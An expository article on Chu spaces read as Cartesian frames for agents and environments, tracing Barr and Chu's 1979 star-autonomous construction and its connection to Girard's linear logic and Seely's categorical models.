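# Chu spaces and linear-logic operations for combining agents and their environments

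## An agent and its environment as a table of outcomes

A Chu space is a table whose rows are one party's options and whose columns are another party's options. Each entry is the outcome of combining its row with its column. In 1979 Michael Barr and Po-Hsiang Chu published a general construction that yields these tables as a special case, and logicians and computer scientists later found uses for them. In 2020 Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed reading the rows as the choices open to an agent and the columns as the ways its environment might be. He called a Chu space read this way a Cartesian frame, or frame for short.

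Representing agents as tables makes an old and rather loose question mathematical. Given several agents, each with its own options and environment, what single agent do they form? In *Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021) use the example of a corporation, which can be described as a single agent acting in the world, as a sales department and a finance department, or, at a finer level, as a CEO, a janitor and a personal assistant. Social choice theory, which studies how to combine individual preferences into a group preference, uses one list of alternatives shared by the members and the group. A calculus of frames deals with actions instead, and the group may have options that no member has alone.

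Two agents can be combined into one in several ways, and each way produces a different table from the same two starting tables. Someone might choose which of the two acts. She might instead have to prepare a plan for each before learning which one the situation calls for, or she might direct both at the same time.

### The definition

Let W be a set of possible outcomes, called worlds. A Chu space over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A and E are sets and · is a function from A × E to W. If the agent chooses option a in A and the environment is e in E, the resulting world is a · e. A and E may each be infinite or empty.

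Garrabrant and colleagues illustrate this with a driver who can take the seaside road or the highway. The seaside road is pleasant in sunshine, dull under cloud, and slow in rain. The highway is the same in all weathers. Here the "worlds" are numbers for how much the driver likes each outcome:

| C | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The table is the decision matrix from decision theory, but its definition includes no probabilities on the columns, and no preferences unless the entries are utilities, as they are here. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the post that opened Garrabrant's 2020 series, assumes that the agent can choose freely among the rows. The resulting theory describes what an agent could do and leaves aside what it will do or ought to do.

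A row can be a whole policy, not just a single bodily movement. Garrabrant's slides for an early talk, *Cartesian Frames* (2020), give an agent two rows, for carrying an umbrella or not, and its environment two columns, for rain or sun. If the agent sees the weather before deciding, the table grows to four rows. The two new rows are "carry it exactly when it rains" and "carry it exactly when the sun shines".

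A column can stand for the weather, another person's decision, or something the agent does not know, and the definition treats all of these alike. Writers on frames often speak of the environment "choosing" a column as a convenient shorthand.

### Two running examples

The first example comes from Garrabrant (2020), in *Sub-Sums and Sub-Tensors*. Two players each have a button that destroys the Earth. If either player presses, the Earth is gone, and if neither does, it survives. Take W = {0, 1}, with 1 for survival. Each player then faces this table, the button frame P:

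| P | other presses | other refrains |
|---|---|---|
| press | 0 | 0 |
| refrain | 0 | 1 |

The entries do not distinguish one player's act from the other's. They show whether the Earth survives and leave out who destroyed it.

In the second example nothing is left out. Jack and Kate each vote for or against holding a party, and their two votes settle everything there is to settle. W has four worlds: yy, yn, ny and nn, with Jack's vote written first. Jack's frame J is

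| J | Kate votes y | Kate votes n |
|---|---|---|
| Jack votes y | yy | yn |
| Jack votes n | ny | nn |

and Kate's frame K is

| K | Jack votes y | Jack votes n |
|---|---|---|
| Kate votes y | yy | ny |
| Kate votes n | yn | nn |

Kate's table is Jack's with the rows and columns exchanged. They are the only two people in the example, so each one's options are the other's environment.

J and K describe the same election and differ only in who counts as the agent. If Jack and Kate together are the agent, the frame has four rows, one for each pair of votes, and a single column, because nothing outside the agent can make a difference. If the agent is a bystander with no vote, the frame has one row and four columns. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* divides its umbrella example in similar ways, taking as the agent first the person alone, then a powerless bystander, and then the person and the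 weather together, which control everything. All of these are frames over the same W.

The button game divides up in the same way. Treated as one agent, the two players have a table with four rows (both press, only the first presses, only the second presses, neither presses) and one column, with entries 0, 0, 0 and 1 from top to bottom. The bystander's table has the same four entries in a single row.

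So a situation has no unique frame. This is part of the formalism's appeal, since a player, the team and an onlooker can all be represented as objects of the same kind. But any claim about how agents combine then needs some way of relating one table to another.

### Morphisms, and why one function runs backward

Take two frames over the same W, C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). A morphism from C to D is a pair of functions, g from A to B and h from F to E, such that

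a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f  for every a in A and every f in F.

The first function carries C's options forward to options in D. The second carries D's environments back to environments in C.

The reversal is easiest to understand by imagining the agent of C taking the place of the agent of D. She knows only her own options, the rows in A, so she needs g to turn each of them into a move in D. The environment she faces is a column f of D. To understand it in her own terms, she needs a column of C, which h supplies. The equation then requires that the resulting world be the same whether it is computed in C, from her option and the translated environment, or in D, from the translated option and the real environment. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, the second post in Garrabrant's series, describes a morphism as this sort of interface, in which each party keeps playing its own game while the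 morphism translates between them.

Running h backward, from F to E, guarantees a translation for every environment that D can produce. If h ran forward like the other function, the matching condition would cover only the columns of D that h reaches. The newcomer could then face one of the other columns with no account of what her options do there.

Garrabrant and colleagues let the driver discover a country road, as fast as the highway in any weather and prettier:

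| D | rainy | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

There is a morphism from C to D in which g sends each road to the road of the same name and h sends each weather to itself. The equation holds in all six cases. There is no morphism from D to C, because g would have to send the country road to a row of C containing 6, and C has no 6.

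This suggests reading a morphism from C to D to mean that D's agent is at least as strong as C's. The equation supports this reading up to a point. If some row a of C guarantees an outcome in a set S whatever the environment, then row g(a) of D does too, because every entry g(a) ⋆ f equals an entry a · h(f) in row a. D's agent can therefore guarantee whatever C's agent can. For example, the driver of C can guarantee an outcome worth at least 5 by taking the highway, so the driver of D can also guarantee at least 5.

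An agent can be stronger in this sense because it has more rows, as the driver does, or because it has fewer columns. In *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames*, a student is unsure whether her teacher is typical or unusually demanding. Once she learns that the teacher is demanding, her frame loses a column, and there is a morphism from the old frame to the smaller one.

The two senses can conflict, as they do in the button game. Let Z be the frame with one row, one column and the single entry 0, so the Earth is doomed and nobody has a choice. There is a morphism from P to Z whose h sends Z's only column to "other presses", where both of the player's options give 0. There is also a morphism from Z to P whose g sends Z's only row to "press", where every entry is 0. By the strength reading, each agent is at least as strong as the other, although one of them might save the Earth and the other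 cannot. Z is the button frame after either the other player has promised to press, which removes a column, or the agent has committed to pressing, which removes a row. The mere existence of a morphism is therefore a crude comparison. Garrabrant's post draws the same lesson from a case in which agent and environment must "handshake" to get anything but the default outcome.

Two large tables with random entries typically have no morphisms between them. Garrabrant knew of no efficient general method for deciding whether a morphism exists, and conjectured that the problem might be NP-complete, which would mean that no known algorithm solves it quickly in all cases.

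### Composition

Morphisms chain together. Suppose the driver, who now knows about the country road, also hears a reliable forecast that excludes rain. Her new frame D′ is

| D′ | cloudy | sunny |
|---|---|---|
| seaside | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 |
| country road | 6 | 6 |

The morphism from D to D′ maps each road to itself and sends "cloudy" and "sunny" back to the columns of the same names in D. Composing the morphism from C to D with this one gives a morphism from C to D′, which sends C's two roads forward into D′'s three roads and D′'s two weathers back into C's three weathers.

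In symbols, (g₁, h₁) after (g₀, h₀) is the pair (g₁ ∘ g₀, h₀ ∘ h₁), where ∘ means "apply the function on the right first". The order flips in the second slot because h₀ and h₁ map environments in the opposite direction from g₀ and g₁. Every frame also has an identity morphism, which sends each row and each column to itself.

A category consists of objects and arrows between them. Arrows that meet end to end compose, composition is associative, and every object has an identity arrow. Frames over W and their morphisms form a category, written Chu(W).

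### The dual

Transposing a table gives another table. The dual of C = (A, E, ·), written C*, is the frame whose agent has the options E and whose environment is A, with the same entries. The dual of the driver's first frame is

| C* | seaside | highway |
|---|---|---|
| rainy | 1 | 5 |
| cloudy | 5 | 5 |
| sunny | 7 | 5 |

Here the weather is the agent and the driver is its environment, although the weather does not deliberate and the numbers still measure the driver's enjoyment. The dual is more natural in the voting example, because K is exactly J*. The button frame is its own transpose, which reflects the two players' identical positions. Transposing a table twice returns the original table.

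Duality also acts on morphisms. If (g, h) is a morphism from C to D, then (h, g) is a morphism from D* to C*. A functor is a map between categories that takes objects to objects and arrows to arrows while preserving composition and identities. The dual is a functor from Chu(W) to the category with the same frames and every arrow reversed. Any theorem about combining agents therefore has a dual theorem about combining environments, which needs no separate proof.

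The transposed table may or may not have a meaningful interpretation. If the columns represent the agent's uncertainty, transposition swaps the agent's choices with its uncertainty. *Additive Operations on Cartesian Frames* describes this as turning "What will I do?" into "What game am I playing?"

### When two tables count as the same

Relabelling the rows and columns of a frame should not produce a new agent. An isomorphism is a morphism in which both g and h are one-to-one correspondences. Two frames with an isomorphism between them differ only in the names and order of their rows and columns. An object with some property is unique up to isomorphism if any two objects with that property have an isomorphism between them.

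Even this is too strict for agents. If two rows agree in every column, they are the same option as far as outcomes go, and the same holds for columns that agree in every row. Merging all such duplicates gives the biextensional collapse of the frame. Two frames C and D are biextensionally equivalent, written C ≃ D, when their collapses are isomorphic.

Add a third player with a third button to the button game. The first player's table now has four columns:

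| | both others press | only the second presses | only the third presses | neither presses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| press | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The first three columns are identical, and merging them gives P again. A player's frame is therefore the same, up to biextensional equivalence, whether the world has one other button or two. This will cause trouble later for any attempt to build the team of two players from two copies of P, because those tables fit a world with a third button equally well.

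This problem comes from how coarsely W describes what happened. To move between levels of description, Garrabrant and colleagues take a function p from W to a smaller set V of worlds and replace every entry w of a frame with p(w). In their example, an agent may or may not ask for chocolate, and the four columns represent different combinations of apples, oranges and chocolate on offer. If the entries name the snack the agent gets, all four columns differ. If they give only the agent's enjoyment, 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate, there are only two distinct columns, one for when chocolate is available and one for when it isn't.

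The same operation links the two running examples. Suppose the party takes place only if both Jack and Kate vote for it, and let p send yy to 1 and the other three worlds to 0. Jack's frame becomes a table with rows (1, 0) and (0, 0). This is the button frame, up to the order of rows and columns, with a vote against the party corresponding to pressing the button. Kate's frame becomes the same table. J and K are different frames at the finer level, where every entry names both votes, but the coarser tables don't distinguish the two voters or rule out a third voter with a veto.

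### The operations in preview

Five operations build new frames from C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆). Their symbols come from linear logic, which treats premises as resources. Four of the operations have a unit, a frame that leaves any other frame unchanged, up to isomorphism, when combined with it.

| Operation | Symbol | The new agent's options | The new environment | Unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
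| Sum | C ⊕ D | an option of C or an option of D | a response for each frame | 0 |
| Product | C & D | an option ready for each frame | an environment of C or an environment of D | ⊤ |
| Tensor | C ⊗ D | an option of C together with an option of D | every environment compatible with both frames | 1 |
| Par | C ⅋ D | every option compatible with both frames | an environment of C together with an environment of D | ⊥ |
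| Linear implication | C ⊸ D | a morphism from C to D | an option of C together with an environment of D | |

Two of the units appeared in the voting example. The bystander's frame, with one row and a column for every world, is 1, and the frame of Jack and Kate as a single agent, with a row for every world and one column, is ⊥. The other two units are tables with no entries, because 0 has one column and no rows, and ⊤ has one row and no columns.

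## Barr and Chu build categories with duality, 1979

Transposing a table twice gives back the original table. Elsewhere in mathematics, taking the dual twice often doesn't return the original object, and Chu spaces came out of an attempt to build categories where it does.

The dual of a real vector space V, written V*, is the space of linear functionals on V, which are the linear functions from V to the real numbers. V* is also a vector space, so it has a dual, V**. Each vector v gives an element of V** that evaluates functionals at v. This matches V with V** exactly if V is finite-dimensional, but if V is infinite-dimensional, V** also has elements that come from no vector. For example, suppose V is the space of real sequences with only finitely many nonzero terms. A linear functional on V is determined by its values on (1, 0, 0, …), (0, 1, 0, …), and so on, which can be any real numbers.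 V* therefore corresponds to the space of all infinite real sequences, which is far larger than V, and V** is larger still.

Analysts usually respond by giving the space a topology, a notion of nearness, and keeping only the continuous functionals. The difficulty is then with the dual, which can carry many different topologies. Abelian groups (groups in which a + b = b + a) present a similar problem. The dual of a topological abelian group consists of the continuous homomorphisms from it to the circle, and the double dual need not give back the original group. It does for locally compact groups, such as the real line. But there is no systematic way to choose a suitable locally compact topology for the group of continuous homomorphisms from one locally compact group to another.

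Michael Barr, a category theorist at McGill University, took up duality during a sabbatical in Zürich in 1975. As he recalls in *The Chu Construction: History of an Idea* (2006), he wanted categories in which the maps between any two objects form an object of the same category, and the dual of an object is the object of maps from it to one fixed object. The maps between two finite abelian groups form another finite abelian group, but none of these groups is suitable as the fixed object. For locally compact abelian groups, the circle is suitable, but the maps between two such groups do not always form a third. Barr published his results in the monograph *∗-Autonomous Categories* (1979), with an appendix by his student Po-Hsiang Chu.

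### What a star-autonomous category is

A category is monoidal if it has a unit object I and an operation ⊗ that combines two objects into one object and two arrows into one arrow. The object (A ⊗ B) ⊗ C must be isomorphic to A ⊗ (B ⊗ C), and both I ⊗ A and A ⊗ I must be isomorphic to A. These isomorphisms must satisfy coherence conditions, which ensure that different routes from one bracketing to another agree. Sets form a monoidal category, with A × B as A ⊗ B and a one-element set as I. Vector spaces also form one with their tensor product, where linear maps out of U ⊗ V correspond to functions of two vectors that are linear in each.

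The category is symmetric if it also has isomorphisms from A ⊗ B to B ⊗ A, again with coherence conditions.

It is closed if, for any two objects B and C, it has an object B ⊸ C, the internal hom, that represents the arrows from B to C. More exactly, arrows A ⊗ B → C must correspond one to one with arrows A → (B ⊸ C), in a way compatible with composition. For sets, B ⊸ C is the set of functions from B to C, and the correspondence turns a function f(a, b) into a function that takes a and returns a function of b.

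For a fixed object ⊥, let A* be A ⊸ ⊥. The closed structure gives an arrow from A to A** for every A, which generalizes evaluating functionals at v. If all these arrows are isomorphisms, ⊥ is a dualizing object. A symmetric monoidal closed category with a dualizing object is a star-autonomous category, or ∗-autonomous in Barr's spelling.

Finite-dimensional vector spaces satisfy the definition, with the real numbers as ⊥. Barr, in *∗-Autonomous Categories and Linear Logic* (1991), calls them probably the prototypical example. Sets do not satisfy it, because a set and its double dual can differ in size. With a two-element ⊥, the dual of a three-element set has 8 elements and the double dual has 256. A larger ⊥ makes the double dual even larger, and an empty or one-element ⊥ reduces it to a single element.

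Complete semilattices, which met Barr's requirements from the start, give an example of duality without linear algebra. A complete semilattice is an ordered set in which every collection of elements has a greatest lower bound, and maps between complete semilattices preserve these bounds. Let ⊥ be the two-element order 0 < 1. Each map from a complete semilattice L to ⊥ is determined by the least element x₀ that it sends to 1, since it sends exactly the elements at or above x₀ to 1. These maps form the dual of L. Raising x₀ sends fewer elements to 1, so the dual is L with its order reversed, and taking the dual again restores L.

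### Mackey's pairs

While drafting the monograph, Barr worried that he had an elaborate theory but only a handful of examples, most of which had required difficult, ad hoc constructions. He found a way to produce more examples in the textbooks he had been reading on topological vector spaces. These textbooks used a device that George Mackey had introduced in his 1942 doctoral dissertation and published in *On Infinite-Dimensional Linear Spaces* (1945).

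The device is a pair of vector spaces, E and E′, with a number ⟨v, φ⟩ for each v in E and φ in E′ that depends linearly on each. Each φ in E′ acts as a linear functional on E, and E′ need not include all such functionals. In *The Chu Construction* (1996), Barr quotes Mackey's remark that one can treat certain topological spaces as "a linear space together with a distinguished family of linear functionals", with no topology.

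The dual of (E, E′) is (E′, E), so taking the dual twice restores the original pair. For example, the finite sequences above form a pair with the space of all sequences, where ⟨v, φ⟩ is the sum of the products of corresponding terms. In the dual pair, arbitrary sequences are the vectors and the finite ones are the functionals. The space of all sequences has many other functionals, but the dual pair does not include them.

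Mackey had the objects of a category but, as Barr notes in *Topological ∗-Autonomous Categories* (2006), he appears never to have defined the maps between them, let alone a space of such maps or a tensor product. Barr wrote down the natural definition. A map from (E, E′) to (F, F′) consists of linear maps f from E to F and f′ from F′ to E′ such that

⟨f(v), ψ⟩ = ⟨v, f′(ψ)⟩  for every v in E and ψ in F′.

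Applying f and then a functional on F gives a functional on E, so functionals map in the opposite direction from f. Apart from notation, the equation here is the one for a morphism of frames, with vectors in place of options and functionals in place of environments.

### The construction Chu(V, k)

Barr saw that this definition uses no special property of vector spaces. Let V now be any symmetric monoidal closed category, and let k be any object of V. An object of the category Chu(V, k) consists of two objects A and E of V and an arrow A ⊗ E → k, called the pairing. A morphism from A ⊗ E → k to B ⊗ F → k consists of arrows g from A to B and h from F to E such that applying g and then the second pairing gives the same arrow A ⊗ F → k as applying h and then the first pairing.

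V must also have pullbacks. A pullback consists of the pairs of elements, one from each of two objects, that have the same image in a third. Here these are the pairs (g, h) that satisfy the matching condition, so the morphisms between two objects of Chu(V, k) form an object of V.

If V is the category of vector spaces and k is the field of real or complex numbers, the construction gives pairs like Mackey's. If V is Set, the category of sets, and k is a set W, then ⊗ is the Cartesian product ×. An arrow A × E → W is then a table with entries in W, so Chu(Set, W) is the category Chu(W) of frames over W.

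A topological space can also be written as a table with W = {0, 1}. Its rows are the points, its columns are the open sets, and each entry records whether a point belongs to a set. A function between spaces is continuous exactly when the preimage of every open set is open, and the map from open sets to their preimages is the backward half of a morphism. In *∗-Autonomous Categories: Once More Around the Track* (1999), Barr credits this observation to the computer scientist Vaughan Pratt and concludes that one can regard a Chu structure on a set as a generalized topology.

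### Solving for the tensor and the internal hom

To make Chu(V, k) star-autonomous, Barr needed an internal hom and a tensor. He worked them out for pairs of vector spaces, but the argument is the same for tables. Let C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆), and write hom(C, D) for the set of morphisms from C to D. Barr guessed that the rows of C ⊸ D should be these morphisms and that the rows of C ⊗ D should be pairs of rows. That left both sets of columns unknown:

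C ⊸ D = (hom(C, D), ?)

C ⊗ D = (A × B, ??)

Closure and duality supply the missing equation. In any star-autonomous category,

(C ⊗ D)* = (C ⊗ D) ⊸ ⊥ ≅ C ⊸ (D ⊸ ⊥) = C ⊸ D*,

where ≅ means "is isomorphic to" and the middle step is the closed structure's correspondence, carried out on internal homs. Taking the dual of both ends gives

C ⊗ D ≅ (C ⊸ D*)*.

The rows of C ⊸ D* are the morphisms from C to D*. Transposing turns them into columns, so ?? must be hom(C, D*). Transposing also turns the unknown columns of C ⊸ D* into the rows of C ⊗ D, which are A × B. Since B is the set of columns of D*, the columns of C ⊸ D* are pairs consisting of a row of C and a column of D*. Replacing D* by D gives A × F for the first unknown. Hence

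C ⊸ D = (hom(C, D), A × F)

C ⊗ D = (A × B, hom(C, D*)).

Each entry is the common value of the two sides of a matching condition. In C ⊸ D, the entry in row (g, h) and column (a, f) is a · h(f), which equals g(a) ⋆ f. A column of C ⊗ D is a pair of functions, g from A to F and h from B to E, such that a · h(b) = b ⋆ g(a) for all a in A and b in B, and this shared value is the column's entry in row (a, b).

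Even the guess about the rows of C ⊸ D follows from closure if the unit is the frame 1, which has one row and a column for each element of W. A morphism from 1 to a frame X chooses a row of X. This choice fixes the morphism's backward half, which must send each column of X to its entry in that row. So the rows of C ⊸ D correspond to morphisms 1 → (C ⊸ D), which correspond by closure to morphisms 1 ⊗ C → D, and therefore to morphisms C → D because 1 is the unit. If the rows of the tensor are A × B, closure and duality determine the rest up to relabelling.

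A small case shows how strongly the matching condition restricts the columns. Let Q have rows 1 and 2, columns 1 and 2, and an entry of 1 where the numbers match and 0 where they differ. A column of Q ⊗ Q needs a function g and a function h from {1, 2} to itself, which makes 16 candidate pairs. The condition is that a = h(b) exactly when b = g(a), so h must be the inverse of g. Only two candidates survive, one in which both functions leave the numbers alone and one in which both swap them:

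| Q ⊗ Q | leave alone | swap |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| (1, 2) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 0 | 1 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 0 |

Barr calls a table separated if it has no duplicate rows and extensional if it has no duplicate columns. The tensor of two extensional tables is always extensional, but the tensor of two separated tables may have duplicate rows that need to be merged. For example, Q has no duplicate rows, but Q ⊗ Q has two pairs of them.

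The example also shows how tables differ from finite-dimensional vector spaces, for which (U ⊗ V)* is isomorphic to U* ⊗ V*. Q is its own transpose, so Q* ⊗ Q* is the table above, with four rows and two columns, while (Q ⊗ Q)* has two rows and four columns. Tensor and par are separate operations in this category because combining two tables and transposing the result can differ from transposing both and combining them.

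### Proving that the formulas work

So far the argument shows only what the operations must be if they exist. Barr calls the formulas "suggestive" and concedes that they prove nothing by themselves. The main thing to check is that morphisms from C ⊗ D to any third frame X = (M, N, •) correspond to morphisms from C to D ⊸ X. For tables, both kinds of morphism unpack into three functions,

p from A × B to M,  u from A × N to F,  v from B × N to E,

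whose outcomes agree for every a in A, b in B and n in N:

a · v(b, n) = b ⋆ u(a, n) = p(a, b) • n.

We start with a morphism from C ⊗ D to X, whose forward half is p. Its backward half sends each column n of X to a column of C ⊗ D, which is a pair of functions, one from A to F and one from B to E. As n varies, these functions give u and v. The first equality holds because each column of C ⊗ D is a morphism from C to D*, and the second is the matching condition for the morphism from C ⊗ D to X.

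Now take a morphism from C to D ⊸ X. Its forward half sends each a to a morphism from D to X, which consists of a function from B to M and a function from N to F. Taken over all a, these functions give p and u, and the matching condition for the morphisms from D to X equates the second and third expressions. The columns of D ⊸ X are the pairs in B × N, so the backward half is v, and the matching condition for the whole morphism equates the first and third. Both descriptions contain the same functions and equations, so the two kinds of morphism correspond one to one.

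The 1996 paper gives this argument for a simpler case, which in terms of tables is the case where W has only one element. All outcomes are then equal, so any three functions satisfy the equations. Barr remarks that someone could have found the construction by starting from this case, without Mackey's pairs, though nobody did.

The dualizing object is the frame ⊥, which has one column and a row for each element of W. A morphism from C to ⊥ amounts to choosing one column e of C, since its map on rows, g, must then satisfy g(a) = a · e. So C ⊸ ⊥ has rows E and columns A × {one element}, and up to relabelling it is the transpose C*. Every frame is therefore isomorphic to its double dual, even though the category of sets has no dualizing object.

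The coherence conditions still had to be checked in the general case, and Barr gave this tedious job to Chu, who needed a project for his master's degree. As Barr explains in his 1991 paper, some steps in Chu's proof relied on a forthcoming result by another mathematician, Szabo. The result never appeared, and others later questioned its claims. Barr offers two ways around the gap. The simpler one assumes that any two different arrows still differ when composed with some arrow out of the unit object. Sets satisfy this because two different functions must disagree on some element, so the tables never depended on the missing result.

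### A construction with no agents in it

Barr had known of six star-autonomous categories, and the construction gave him infinitely many, since almost any choice of V and k produces one. In *The Separated Extensional Chu Category* (1998), he recalls that it had seemed "too-simple-to-be-interesting" at the time, and he did not ask how it related to the topological categories he had built by hand. The construction was more or less forgotten until 1987, when he learned of linear logic and saw that star-autonomous categories provide models of it.

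One can treat real vector spaces topologically by starting from normed spaces, from finite-dimensional Euclidean spaces, or from the real numbers as a field with no interesting topology. Each starting point gives two categories, one of spaces with the weakest topology for their functionals and one of spaces with the strongest. Barr proved in 2006 that all six categories are equivalent to the category of pairs in which no two different vectors agree on every functional and no two different functionals agree on every vector. In this setting, a chosen set of functionals can replace a topology, as Mackey may have hoped.

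Barr's rows were vectors, group elements or points, and his columns were mostly functionals on them. None of this work was about agents, but the construction also suits agents and their environments. Ordinary duality computes V* from V, whereas a Chu space specifies both sides from the start. Its columns need not be any particular kind of function on the rows, just as an agent's environment is not derived from its options. Swapping the two sides gives another object in the same category. Because k can be any object, a set of possible worlds can replace the real numbers. The tensor later used to model two agents acting as a team is the one Barr obtained by solving for two unknown sets of columns.

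## Linear logic and the first game readings, 1987 to 1991

Jean-Yves Girard (1987), a logician at the University of Paris VII, introduced linear logic, which revived Barr's construction. The logic grew out of his observation that, in a mathematical model he had been studying, the ordinary implication "if C then D" split into two simpler operations. The first, written !C, supplies C as often as needed. The second, written ⊸, uses its input exactly once to produce D. Ordinary implication is then !C ⊸ D.

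A sequent such as C₁, C₂ ⊢ D means that D follows from the premises C₁ and C₂. Ordinary logic has two rules for changing the list of premises. Contraction turns a proof from C, C into a proof from C alone, so a premise can be used more than once. Weakening adds a premise that the proof never uses. Both are harmless for facts, since "it is raining" stays true however many conclusions anyone draws from it. Girard kept the two rules only for formulas marked with "!", which he pronounced "of course". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Linear Logic* (2006) describes the result as a logic that treats formulas as resources.

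If a café sells tea and cake for one coin each, then coin ⊢ tea and coin ⊢ cake. Contraction would let a single coin buy both, and weakening would let two coins buy one tea, with the second coin disappearing. Linear logic blocks both inferences.

### How "and" and "or" each split in two

Ordinary logic can state its rule for proving "C and D" in two ways. In the first, if C is provable from a list of premises Γ and D is provable from a list Θ, then "C and D" is provable from the combined list Γ, Θ. In the second, if C and D are each provable from the same list Γ, then "C and D" is provable from Γ. Contraction and weakening make the two rules interchangeable. The second rule follows from the first by taking Θ to be another copy of Γ and contracting the duplicates. The first follows from the second by weakening both proofs until each has the premises Γ, Θ.

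Without contraction and weakening, the two rules define different connectives. The combined-list rule gives tensor, ⊗. At the café it yields coin, coin ⊢ tea ⊗ cake, so two coins buy both items. The shared-list rule gives &, pronounced "with", and yields coin ⊢ tea & cake. The customer pays one coin and chooses one item, so the café must be able to supply either.

Linear logic also splits "or" into two connectives. With ⊕, pronounced "plus", the café chooses which item to supply. A café that has run out of cake can therefore still sell tea ⊕ cake for a coin, but it can't sell tea & cake. A customer who buys tea ⊕ cake needs a plan for either item.

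The remaining connective, par (⅋), is easiest to understand through negation. Let coin* be a bill for one coin. In linear logic a formula can cross the ⊢ sign if it is negated, so coin ⊢ tea is equivalent to ⊢ coin*, tea. Commas on the right of ⊢ mean ⅋, just as commas on the left mean ⊗. The café's price for tea is therefore coin* ⅋ tea, which is equivalent to coin ⊸ tea. This formula links the bill to the tea, so whoever pays the bill gets the tea. With coin* ⊗ tea, the customer has a tea and, separately, a bill, as if she had bought on credit. This doesn't follow from the café's prices, because the tensor rule would require a separate proof of tea from no premises.

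By the same reasoning, tea ⅋ cake is equivalent to tea* ⊸ cake. If the customer owes a friend a tea, the café takes over the debt and gives the customer a cake. Since ⅋ is symmetric, the customer can also use the deal to exchange a debt of one cake for a tea.

| Formula | The deal | Price |
|---|---|---|
| tea ⊗ cake | the customer gets both | two coins |
| tea & cake | the customer chooses one | one coin |
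| tea ⊕ cake | the café chooses one | one coin |
| tea ⅋ cake | the café takes over a debt of one item and supplies the other | not derivable from the two prices, for any number of coins |

### The rules

The general rules have lists of formulas on both sides of ⊢, because the right-hand rule for ⅋ starts with its two halves as separate formulas on the right. Γ, Θ, Δ and Ψ stand for any such lists.

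| | To conclude the formula | To use it as a premise |
|---|---|---|
| ⊗ | from Γ ⊢ C, Δ and Θ ⊢ D, Ψ infer Γ, Θ ⊢ C ⊗ D, Δ, Ψ | from Γ, C, D ⊢ Δ infer Γ, C ⊗ D ⊢ Δ |
| ⅋ | from Γ ⊢ C, D, Δ infer Γ ⊢ C ⅋ D, Δ | from Γ, C ⊢ Δ and Θ, D ⊢ Ψ infer Γ, Θ, C ⅋ D ⊢ Δ, Ψ |
| & | from Γ ⊢ C, Δ and Γ ⊢ D, Δ infer Γ ⊢ C & D, Δ | from Γ, C ⊢ Δ or from Γ, D ⊢ Δ infer Γ, C & D ⊢ Δ |
| ⊕ | from Γ ⊢ C, Δ or from Γ ⊢ D, Δ infer Γ ⊢ C ⊕ D, Δ | from Γ, C ⊢ Δ and Γ, D ⊢ Δ infer Γ, C ⊕ D ⊢ Δ |
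| ⊸ | from Γ, C ⊢ D, Δ infer Γ ⊢ C ⊸ D, Δ | from Γ ⊢ C, Δ and Θ, D ⊢ Ψ infer Γ, Θ, C ⊸ D ⊢ Δ, Ψ |

Logicians call ⊗, ⅋ and ⊸ multiplicative, and & and ⊕ additive. The two groups differ in their rules that start from two sequents. A multiplicative rule divides the resources between the two proofs, so each formula in the combined lists comes from only one of them, while an additive rule lets both proofs use the same resources. For example, the same coin appears in both proofs behind tea & cake, but it is spent only once because the customer's choice determines which proof is used.

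Negation exchanges the two columns of the table, so ⊗ is dual to ⅋ and & is dual to ⊕. For example, (C & D)* is C* ⊕ D*. The symbols make this easy to miss because ⊕ looks like the dual of ⊗. The mathematician Robert Seely tried to persuade people to write × and + for & and ⊕, which would have made the duality clearer, but Girard's symbols remained standard.

The unit of &, written ⊤, makes up for some of the lost weakening because Γ ⊢ ⊤, Δ holds for any lists Γ and Δ. A customer with two coins can't get just a tea, but she can get tea ⊗ ⊤, where ⊤ uses up the spare coin.

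### Seely's correspondence

Seely (1989), in *Linear Logic, ∗-Autonomous Categories and Cofree Coalgebras*, asked what sort of category has the structure of linear logic, and found that Barr had already described it in 1979, before linear logic existed. The logic itself gives such a category, whose objects are formulas and whose arrows from C to D are derivations of C ⊢ D. Some derivations must count as equal, such as two that apply the same rules in an immaterially different order. Arrows compose by the cut rule, which joins a proof of C to a proof that uses C as a premise.

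Star-autonomous categories interpret the multiplicative part of linear logic, because their defining features match rules of the logic. The tensor interprets ⊗ and the commas on the left of a sequent, while par interprets the commas on the right. The rule for concluding C ⊸ D is reversible, which gives the one-to-one correspondence that makes the category closed. The isomorphism between an object and its double dual interprets the equivalence of C and C**.

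The category also needs finite products to interpret the additives & and ⊤. It then has coproducts, the dual notion, because C ⊕ D can be defined as (C* & D*)*. Seely called a star-autonomous category with finite products a linear category. He showed how to build a linear category from any linear logic and a linear logic from any linear category, so that applying one construction and then the other returns an equivalent system.

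These models represent proofs as well as provability. De Paiva (2007) explains in *Dialectica and Chu Constructions* that such a semantics maps each proof to an arrow, whereas a truth-value semantics only classifies formulas as true or false. In classical logic, the double negation law collapses the category so that there is at most one arrow from one object to another, and every proof of a given sequent maps to the same arrow. Linear logic has the double negation law without this collapse, which is why two frames can have many different morphisms between them.

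Interpreting the operator ! requires more arrows in the category: one from !C to C for using the formula once, one from !C to the tensor unit for discarding it, and one from !C to !C ⊗ !C for copying it. Seely also asked for an isomorphism between !C ⊗ !D and !(C & D). In the café example, an unlimited supply of tea together with an unlimited supply of cake amounts to an unlimited supply of choices between the two.

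Researchers have disagreed about how much more to require. Barr (2001), in *Accessible categories and models of linear logic*, identifies the existence of cofree coalgebras as the only essential gap between star-autonomous categories and linear logic. Here this means that !C is the most general object that supports copying and discarding and has an arrow to C. Seely thought this requirement might be too strong, because one of Girard's own models of linear logic doesn't meet it. But logicians later found that Seely's conditions can assign different arrows to two proofs that should be equal, and current definitions of ! are stricter than his.

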